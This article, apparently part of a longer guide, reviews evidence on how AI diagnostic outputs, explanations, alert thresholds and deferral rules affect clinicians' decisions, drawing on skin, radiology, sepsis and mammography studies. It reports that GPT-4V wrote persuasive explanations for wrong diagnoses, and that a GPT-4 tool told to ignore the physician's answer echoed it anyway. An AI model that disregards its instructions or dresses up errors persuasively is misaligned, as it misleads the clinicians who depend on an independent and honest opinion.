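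The results are different when doctors diagnose from a written case. Sánchez found one randomised trial of this, in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74% (p = .60). GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Sánchez chose the studies for his review by hand and worked alone, so he may have missed other trials, and newer models may produce different results. But the doctors in this trial missed most of the benefit that GPT-4's accuracy could have given them, as did the radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

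One possible reason for the contrast is that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at it. If the software marks a fold in the bowel wall as a polyp, she can see the error within seconds. A suggested diagnosis with "85%" next to it gives her nothing comparable to look at, so she has to decide how much to trust it.

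## How the display and the explanation change the decision

Developers can show a doctor more than "85%" beside a diagnosis. For example, they can add the probabilities of the other diagnoses or an explanation of the answer. Researchers have tested many of these displays, and the results depend heavily on how often the software was right.

### Six displays of one output

This table shows six ways to put Ruth's result on a screen, using the version of her model that included pulmonary embolism. (The grade is "high" from 90%, "medium" from 50% and "low" below that, and the range is invented.)

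| Display | What Ruth's doctor sees | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage | Pneumonia 52% | That a clot comes second |
| Every probability | Pneumonia 52%, embolism 32%, heart failure 12%, lung disease flare 4% | How firm the figures are |
| Grade | Pneumonia, medium confidence | The clot, and whether the score was 50% or 89% |
| Range | Pneumonia 35–69% | The clot |
| Set | Pneumonia or embolism | Which is more likely |
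| No answer | "Confidence too low" | Any of the figures |

Ruth most needs to see whether the clot is among the possible diagnoses. If the display showed only a single 52%, she couldn't tell whether the other 48% included a clot or covered ten harmless conditions. Listing every probability solves this, but a model with 30 diagnoses would need 30 lines. If the developer shows only the top few, a rare and dangerous diagnosis can be left out.

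Confidence grades such as "high" and "medium" are quick to read, but they exaggerate some differences and hide others. Suppose the screen shows high confidence in green and medium in amber, with the cutoff at 90%. A score of 89% is amber and 91% is green, although a well-calibrated system would be wrong 11 times in 100 at 89% and 9 times in 100 at 91%. Scores of 91% and 99% are both green, although errors are nine times as common at 91%.

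Ruth's doctor can tell from the range that the 52% is uncertain, provided she knows what kind of range it is. A wide range doesn't mean that Ruth's illness is mild or that pneumonia is unlikely.

The set puts the clot on the same footing as pneumonia, which may be enough to make the doctor order a scan. But with a cut-off of 15%, a patient with 80% for pneumonia and 16% for embolism would get the same set as Ruth. And if the software gives no answer, it can't mislead the doctor, but she also loses the 32%. She might not even know why the screen is blank, because a missing blood test could have the same effect as a difficult case. (In the United States, the form of the output can also affect how the FDA regulates the software.)

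### Testing the displays on people

The best-known early comparison, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), predates language-model tools. In it, 302 raters sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Seeing the software's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither a single probability of malignancy nor similar images with known diagnoses helped. The task favoured the full list, since a malignancy score doesn't distinguish between benign diagnoses. When the researchers made the software give faulty answers, it misled raters at every level of experience, including experts.

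Evidence on prediction sets comes mostly from lay people doing tasks such as labelling photographs. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that on easy images, conformal sets did no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because ordinary confidence scores are least reliable on such images, but labelling a photograph is a very different task from deciding whether to scan Ruth for a clot.

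Language-model answers raise another question, because a single answer can contain several claims, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much of this to show. They gave 192 people eight medical questions that most lay people could not answer, each with a written response from GPT-4o mini. Four responses were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of these forms:

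- a bar with one figure for the whole response
- a diagram that split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a figure for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. Because half the responses were wrong, more agreement was not in itself an improvement. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links provided, as if they were relying on the figures instead of outside evidence. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

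Villavicencio and colleagues used the same responses in every group but measured uncertainty in different ways. The word shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used confidence figures that the model generated as text. So the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of the numbers' source. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, so a word could be dark red even with no uncertainty in the model's diagnosis.

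Small changes in phrasing can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

### Explanations for lay people and physicians

A percentage shows how sure the software is but not why. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of ways to explain a prediction. This preprint includes detailed statistical tables, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. Everyone in the experiment saw a predicted diagnosis for a photograph of skin, with the model's confidence. Some saw only this, and others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language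 model.

The researchers' own image classifier made the diagnosis, and they then asked GPT-4V, a language model, to explain it. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V argued for the wrong answer. In one example, the classifier had called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry in its explanation. Such an explanation can sound convincing without revealing anything about how the classifier reached its answer.

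The 623 lay participants had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The classifier was right on 10 of each person's 12 images, and participants' overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with its help. Nearly all of the gain came from participants calling fewer harmless moles cancer, and their accuracy on melanomas barely changed. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each display.

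| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They rank first in the last column because the AI was right so often. If it had been right only half the time and the effects had stayed the same, lay people would have lost 3.9 points with the written explanations and 3.0 with the prediction alone. The gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions was significantly wider with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .035), but the difference in overall accuracy between those two displays was not significant.

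The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses in their own words, from a photograph and no patient history. News accounts of the results give different impressions of whether explanations hurt their performance. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation came with bad advice.

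The preprint's tables show that physicians improved with every display.

| Display | Gain in first diagnosis being right | Gain in right diagnosis being among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
| Similar images | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Language-model explanation | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

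Prediction alone has the highest figure in the first column, but the differences between displays are not statistically significant. The gain with written explanations was 8.1 points smaller than with the prediction alone, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. In the second column, the heat map ranks first. So the tables don't show that explanations harmed physicians or that any one display was best.

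The evidence that physicians resisted bad advice is also weak. Their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but without help they had put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of images, so there were few correct answers for bad advice to spoil. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions on average, and about half of them gave an answer before seeing the AI's. If the wrongly predicted images were about as hard as the rest, that half would have started with roughly 22 right answers in total, or five or six for each display. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with written explanations could have been anywhere from 9 points lower to 15 points higher than with the prediction alone.

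Xu and colleagues also counted how many people were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. Fewer physicians than medical students met this definition, and deferential people had been less accurate to begin with. But people who are bad at the task will tend to meet the definition whether or not they follow the AI's advice. For example, a physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two images that the AI got wrong would get both wrong 78% of the time, and so would count as deferential.

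The larger loss came from physicians not fully using correct advice. The AI in the experiment was designed to be right about 79% of the time, yet physicians using it put the correct diagnosis first for only about 33% of images and anywhere among their three for about 60%. Many of them seem to have added the AI's answer to their list but kept their own at the top.

(One oddity is that the physicians' tables include an "under 18" age group. At least one participant must have entered false details or not been a physician.)

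Written explanations may have helped physicians judge their own answers. With them, the correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI. Other studies suggest that explanations raise confidence in general. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when it gave explanations. An eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports that explanations also improved accuracy.

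### Reasoning in steps or a list of possibilities

When a language model makes the diagnosis, the form of its answer can affect both how accurate the answer is and what the doctor does with it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

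| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed GPT-4 when diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was also significantly larger than the gains with the other two formats. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes.

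The last column supports only part of that conclusion. Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no fewer than with the short answer. If the reasoning had helped them catch errors, it should also have beaten the short answer, which contained hardly any reasoning. It seems more likely that the list made them worse at catching errors.

In one of the cases, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and signs of cancer throughout her body. The step-by-step answer correctly gave melanoma of the eye. The list of five conditions put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on how people judge branching diagrams of possible causes, which suggests that a longer list feels more complete. A radiologist who weighs five named possibilities may stop looking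 for a sixth. Ruth's doctor would face the same risk with a list that left out embolism.

GPT-4's own accuracy also differed between formats. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the short answer and 13 with the list. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one more correct answer in 20 could add up to 4.5 percentage points to their accuracy, and three more could add up to 13.5. These gains could account for much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer and all of its advantage over the list. The radiologists also saw different mistakes in each format, so the rates in the last column are hard to compare.

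The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways, with conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without help. As the researchers point out, the second test excludes the cases in which the format changed GPT-4's answer, which may also be where the format matters most to doctors.

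A hospital choosing a format may not need to know why step-by-step reasoning did best, since asking for it improved both the model's answers and the radiologists'. But the result may not apply to newer models, which often reason before answering, whatever format the user requests. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists could become more useful as models improve. None of the formats in their study included a confidence score, so it didn't test whether a low percentage beside the first item in a list would have made radiologists more careful.

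### Explaining a biased model

Explanations could be most valuable when a model has learned something it shouldn't have, because a heat map might show that the software is relying on the wrong part of an X-ray. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs can't meet the body's needs, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

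Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, give patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia because of their age. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
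| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that a heat map shows which areas of the image affected the software's output but not how they affected it. Clinicians have to recognise that a highlighted area outside the lungs is a sign of bias, and about two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way. Training might therefore make the heat maps more useful, though the study didn't test that.

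Explanations may work better if the user can check each step. Three experiments outside medicine, with participants who were not clinicians, offer some support for this. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

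In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 people worked alone or with different kinds of help. The AI was wrong on four out of ten puzzles. People who saw a probability for every option corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, and those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2%. The differences across all the displays were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and these two groups saw predictions from different models, so the result is only weak evidence that probabilities help more than explanations on such puzzles.

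The third experiment used logic questions from the US law school admission test, and the order reversed. People who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 47.0% for those who saw a probability for every option. They followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they missed over half of its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best display depends on the task. The explanations may have helped here because a reader can check a logical argument against the question line by line, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check.

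By that reasoning, a written explanation would help Ruth's doctor if it listed facts she could verify, such as "temperature 38.9 °C, no leg swelling recorded". After reading the second item, she might go back and look at Ruth's calf. An explanation that only described why pneumonia was likely would probably not help.

### Making the clinician do some of the work

Some designs require the clinician to check the software's answer before using it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested one for chest X-rays. The software retrieves images labelled with its predicted diagnosis, and the clinician decides whether the patient's X-ray looks like them. A wrong diagnosis gets through only if the software retrieves the wrong images and the clinician accepts the match. Clinicians were more accurate with this method, particularly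 radiologists who were unsure of their own answer.

Similar images did not stand out in either of the skin studies. The difference may be that a busy doctor can skip the similar images when the predicted diagnosis is already on the screen. Reading an X-ray also suits comparison with examples better than some other tasks do, so it is too early to expect the same benefit elsewhere.

Asking doctors to judge the software's output does not always help. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems for Determining Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*. Physicians read a case and a list of possible diagnoses from an AI system, and some of them first had to judge whether the right diagnosis was on the list. They were no more accurate than the physicians who just saw the list. This isn't very surprising,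 because a doctor who can tell whether the right diagnosis is on the list has mostly worked out what it is already. Doctors using the X-ray method have the easier task of comparing two pictures.

The simplest option is to make doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. Xu and colleagues recommend this because they think seeing the AI's answer first makes people defer to it. Their evidence for physicians is weak. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI's answer and a written explanation came first. Columbia DBMI describes the effect of order as noticeable, but the preprint's appendix reports no significant difference for physicians, and the measure has the flaw described above. Once everyone had seen the AI's answer and given a second answer of their own, the order made almost no difference to accuracy (2 points, p = .572).

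There is also evidence for showing the suggestion first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The evidence for both orders could be sound, because an early suggestion has more influence, which helps if it is correct and harms if it is wrong. If Ruth's doctor had seen "pneumonia or embolism" before examining her, she might have checked for a swollen calf. An early "pneumonia 77%" from the model that left out embolism would have given her one more reason not to check.

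Recording the doctor's opinion first also gives developers the data they need to test whether a confidence score is human-aligned. Spending an extra minute per case on this is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but a doctor who has to type an opinion for every routine X-ray will soon start typing anything just to move on.

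## Thresholds, alerts and the division of work

Even if the software shows Ruth's doctor a 32% chance of a clot, the doctor still has to decide whether that is high enough to order a scan. A hospital that sets up an alert makes this kind of decision in advance for every patient. If it also lets software clear some cases without a clinician's review, it is deciding whose cases no clinician will look at.

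### The action threshold

Acting on a score can help a patient who has the disease and harm one who doesn't. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient with the disease and H the harm of acting on a patient without it, both compared with doing nothing. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

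If finding a clot does nine times as much good as a needless scan does harm, then H = 1, B = 9 and the threshold is 10%. Ruth's 32% is well above it, so her doctor should order the scan. Drugs that dissolve clots can cause serious bleeding, so H is much larger for them. If H were 6 and B were still 9, the threshold for the drug would be 40%, and Ruth's 32% would justify the scan but not the drug.

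The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the trade-off that an existing threshold implies. A hospital that alerts at 50% is treating the harm of a needless response as equal to the benefit of a useful one, even if nobody there has thought about it. The formula only works with a well-calibrated probability, so a hospital would first have to convert the Epic sepsis score into one.

A vendor's default threshold implies a ratio of H to B that may not suit a given ward. H is small if an alert only prompts a nurse to take another look, and larger if it starts a course of antibiotics. B may be small in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. On a surgical ward at night, B could be large, but each false alert takes one of very few nurses away from other patients.

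The score may also work less well on some wards than on others. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92 at the two health systems where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 at the two where most began later. They think the model is better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than ones that start in hospital. Four health systems are too few to confirm this, and they didn't report results for emergency departments and wards separately. But a threshold that works for a whole hospital could easily be wrong for a ward where sepsis typically starts a week after surgery.

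### What an alert costs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It goes off for 40 of the 50 patients with the condition and misses 10. It also goes off for 95 of the 950 patients without it. The table compares these results with those from a higher cut-off, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%.

| Cut-off | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
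|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| Higher | 30 | 38 | 20 | 44% |

With B = 9 and H = 1, the lower cut-off is worth 40 × 9 − 95 = 265 and the higher one 30 × 9 − 38 = 232, so the hospital should choose the lower cut-off. If B were 4, the values would be 65 and 82, and the hospital should choose the higher cut-off.

With B = 4 and H = 1, the action threshold is 20%. Moving from the higher cut-off to the lower one adds 67 patients, of whom only 10 (15%) have the condition, which is below the threshold. The positive predictive value alone would have misled the hospital here, because 30% of all patients flagged at the lower cut-off have the condition. The easy cases with very high scores raise that average.

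These sums assume that someone responds to every alert. But clinicians who get many false alerts tend to start ignoring all alerts, including true ones, which is known as alert fatigue. If staff responded to half the alerts at the lower cut-off and 80% at the higher one, they would reach 20 and 24 patients with the condition, respectively, so the less sensitive alert would help more people. H should therefore include how much each false alert reduces the chance that clinicians respond to the next true one, though nobody has a good figure for this.

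A running score makes the problem worse, because one patient can set off an alert repeatedly. At Michigan, the Epic model produced a median of 93 scores per patient. Wong and colleagues calculated how many scores above the cut-off staff would have to investigate for each one followed by sepsis. Across the four health systems, the number was 24 to 69 when they counted only sepsis that began within 4 hours, 21 to 35 within 12 hours, and 4 to 8 at any time during the stay. Four to eight might be acceptable if the response is to put the patient on a watch list, but a doctor who has to come to the bedside each time is likely to care more about the next few hours.

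In a study by Tuttle and colleagues, a cut-off of 25 produced 24 false alerts for each true one. They judged that this rate would probably be unsustainable in routine care, but they didn't measure how clinicians responded.

One remedy is to silence the alert for a patient once it has gone off. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. And if Ruth's alert went off at 9:30 p.m. and her doctor dismissed it, the software wouldn't warn the night staff if she got worse at 1 a.m. A developer could let the alert go off again during the silence if the score rose sharply.

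Another remedy is to have a nurse check each patient before anyone calls a doctor. In the example with 135 alerts, a nurse who passed on 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones would send the doctor 36 patients with the condition and 19 without it. The doctor would then find the condition in 65% of the patients she saw, at the cost of four more missed cases. In practice the nurse would probably do worse than this, since she would be looking at many of the same vital signs that had set off the alert. (Whether an alert is time-critical also affects its position under US device law.)

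### Sepsis alerts since 2021

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, a test of version 1 of the Epic model. At the standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. This means it flagged about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. The same paper quotes positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments.

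The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the two versions because the four health systems kept version 1 running silently after they switched to version 2. With both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. Version 2 therefore roughly halves the number of patients staff have to check for each case caught. But 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged didn't develop sepsis, and doctors already suspected sepsis in some of those who did.

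Version 2 may not be the best model available either. Wong and colleagues note that published AUROCs for other recent systems, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, are generally higher. Those figures come from different hospitals and patients, so the comparison is only rough.

None of this shows whether the alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and they say researchers still need to. An alert with a good AUROC could bring no benefit at a hospital where staff already treat sepsis quickly, while one with a mediocre AUROC could help if the warning goes to someone who can act on it at once.

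### Who goes first

An alert interrupts the clinician with the software's answer. When a diagnosis can wait a few minutes, a hospital can choose the order of work. The clinician can commit to an answer before seeing the software's, see the software's first, or work separately from the software and have someone compare the results.

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The software was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. In one arm, 27 physicians saw the software's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first wrote their answers using only ordinary resources, such as Google and medical databases, and then pasted them into the software with the case. In both arms, the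 software could then list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticize each diagnosis.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone seems to be the median. The scores are marks on a 19-point scale that gives credit for sensible alternatives, evidence and next steps as well as the right diagnosis, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right.

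Physicians did better with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether they saw its answer first or later. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = .026), which is suggestive but covers only part of the scale.

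A little of the gain from 75% to 82% might have come from physicians taking a second look at the case rather than from the AI. The trial had no separate control group, and the 75% is the average for the first answers of the same physicians who later reached 82%. After physicians saw the AI's answer, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

The physicians also influenced the software. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each arm. When the physician had answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the AI had been told to ignore the physician's answer. A doctor who types "I think it's pneumonia" and gets "pneumonia" back has therefore not received an independent second opinion, and she would be wrong to multiply the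 odds as if she had. A developer could prevent this by running the model on the case alone and holding back the result until the doctor has answered.

The GPT-4 trial described earlier, which found almost no benefit for doctors, used the same cases and a similar model. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the design of the software. They may be right, but only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

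The AI alone scored higher than the unaided physicians, which favours showing its answer first. With a weaker model, showing the answer first could do harm. The written cases also included all the facts, so physicians had no chance to miss a sign such as a swollen calf during an examination.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, radiologists worked fully independently of the AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had found anything. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. It doesn't reduce the amount of reading radiologists do. The study also tested one radiologist plus the AI, and this pair found 4% more cancers than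 two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests.

### Deferring the uncertain cases

A hospital can save more work by letting the software settle the cases where its confidence is high and defer the rest to a clinician. The obvious rule, deferring whenever confidence is low, doesn't account for whether the clinician would do any better.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, takes the clinician into account. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. It leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and needs only three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's conclusion and the true diagnosis. The hospital chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 to set the balance between catching disease and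 avoiding false alarms, and the system looks for the deferral rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

The rule follows from asking what deferral would change. If the AI's score z is above its cut-off, the AI reports disease, so deferring makes a difference only when the clinician would say no. That is a gain if the patient is healthy and a loss if she is ill. The system should therefore defer when

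(1 − λ) × P(z and clinician says no | healthy) > λ × P(z and clinician says no | ill)

Below the cut-off, the AI reports no disease, and deferring pays when

λ × P(z and clinician says yes | ill) > (1 − λ) × P(z and clinician says yes | healthy)

Choosing λ means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 invented X-rays, with a penalty of 9 for each missed case and 1 for each false alarm. The AI reports disease when the score is 50 or higher.

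| AI score | Patients | Ill | AI: missed / false alarms | Clinician: missed / false alarms | Cost: AI / clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 700 | 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 30 | 27 / 39 |
| 20–49 | 150 | 9 | 9 / 0 | 3 / 20 | 81 / 47 |
| 50–79 | 100 | 30 | 0 / 70 | 3 / 20 | 70 / 47 |
| 80–100 | 50 | 45 | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 20 |

The clinician does better than the AI on cases scored from 20 to 79, so the system defers those 250 cases to the clinician and decides the other 750. The total cost is 126, compared with 183 for the AI alone and 153 for the clinician alone.

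In real data, few past cases have any given score, and many different cut-offs can look equally good. Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the data so that the estimate for each score also uses cases with similar scores. This made little difference with large datasets, but it helped in a US dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

A test of CoDoC used mammograms of 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each examination and a third settles some disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to that process, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0%. With a different setting, specificity rose instead, from 96.1% to 96.9%, and the number of human readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

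On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial programs but not on the two best. To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC's deferral rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases used to test it, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then it could hardly beat those two programs. They were so much better than the radiologists that the confidence score couldn't identify cases where deferring would help. A hospital can run the same check before it commits to a deferral system.

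All of these results come from simulations using old records. The radiologists had read the images as usual, without knowing that software would later decide most cases and leave them the difficult ones. A more recent system that takes the same approach to grading liver scarring cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging*.

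### Two ways to divide mammograms

Two large studies have tried dividing the work in breast screening. In MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, the AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every examination, and a second also read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* explains. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images.

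*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women whose radiologists could choose whether to use the software. The software gave a confident "normal" tag to 57% of examinations, and radiologists could see the tag before they read the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" that warned the radiologist only after she had read the images and called them normal. It then showed her the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider. The software gave no assessment of the examinations in between.

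| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 1.55 / 1.76 | Follow-up not complete |
| Reduction in reading | 44% | 57%, in a simulation |

Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screening examination that found no cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate was 12% lower with AI in the MASAI trial, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed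 to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did. As Gommers notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), it wasn't large enough to show that AI was better.

There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). The researchers report these differences only descriptively, but both favor AI. Together with the drop in reading, they make a good case for the Swedish arrangement, in which a confident score removes one of the two readings but never both.

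PRAIM's results warrant more caution. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, so the women in the two groups weren't comparable. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the 6.7 and 5.7 in the table are statistically corrected. The correction held up in several checks, but it replaced the original analysis plan. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

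The safety net appeared after the radiologist had made her own decision, in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the study's AI group (fewer than one in 100). Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these examinations, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 warnings. Those diagnoses made up 12% of all the cancers in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody knows yet how many cancers were among the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected.

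Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. The rate was 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. For these cancers, the benefit (B in the threshold formula) is uncertain and could be negative for some women. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which makes a benefit more likely.

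### The cases that are left

If a hospital lets software clear the easy cases, cancer will be more common among those that remain. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers were in examinations the software tagged as normal. Without those examinations, the rate would have been 14.2 per 1,000.

A radiologist who read this new mix but still expected cancer in 6 of every 1,000 cases would underestimate the risk in every doubtful image. Radiologists would also see far fewer normal breasts, which might make it harder for them, especially trainees, to keep a sense of what normal looks like. The studies above didn't measure this.

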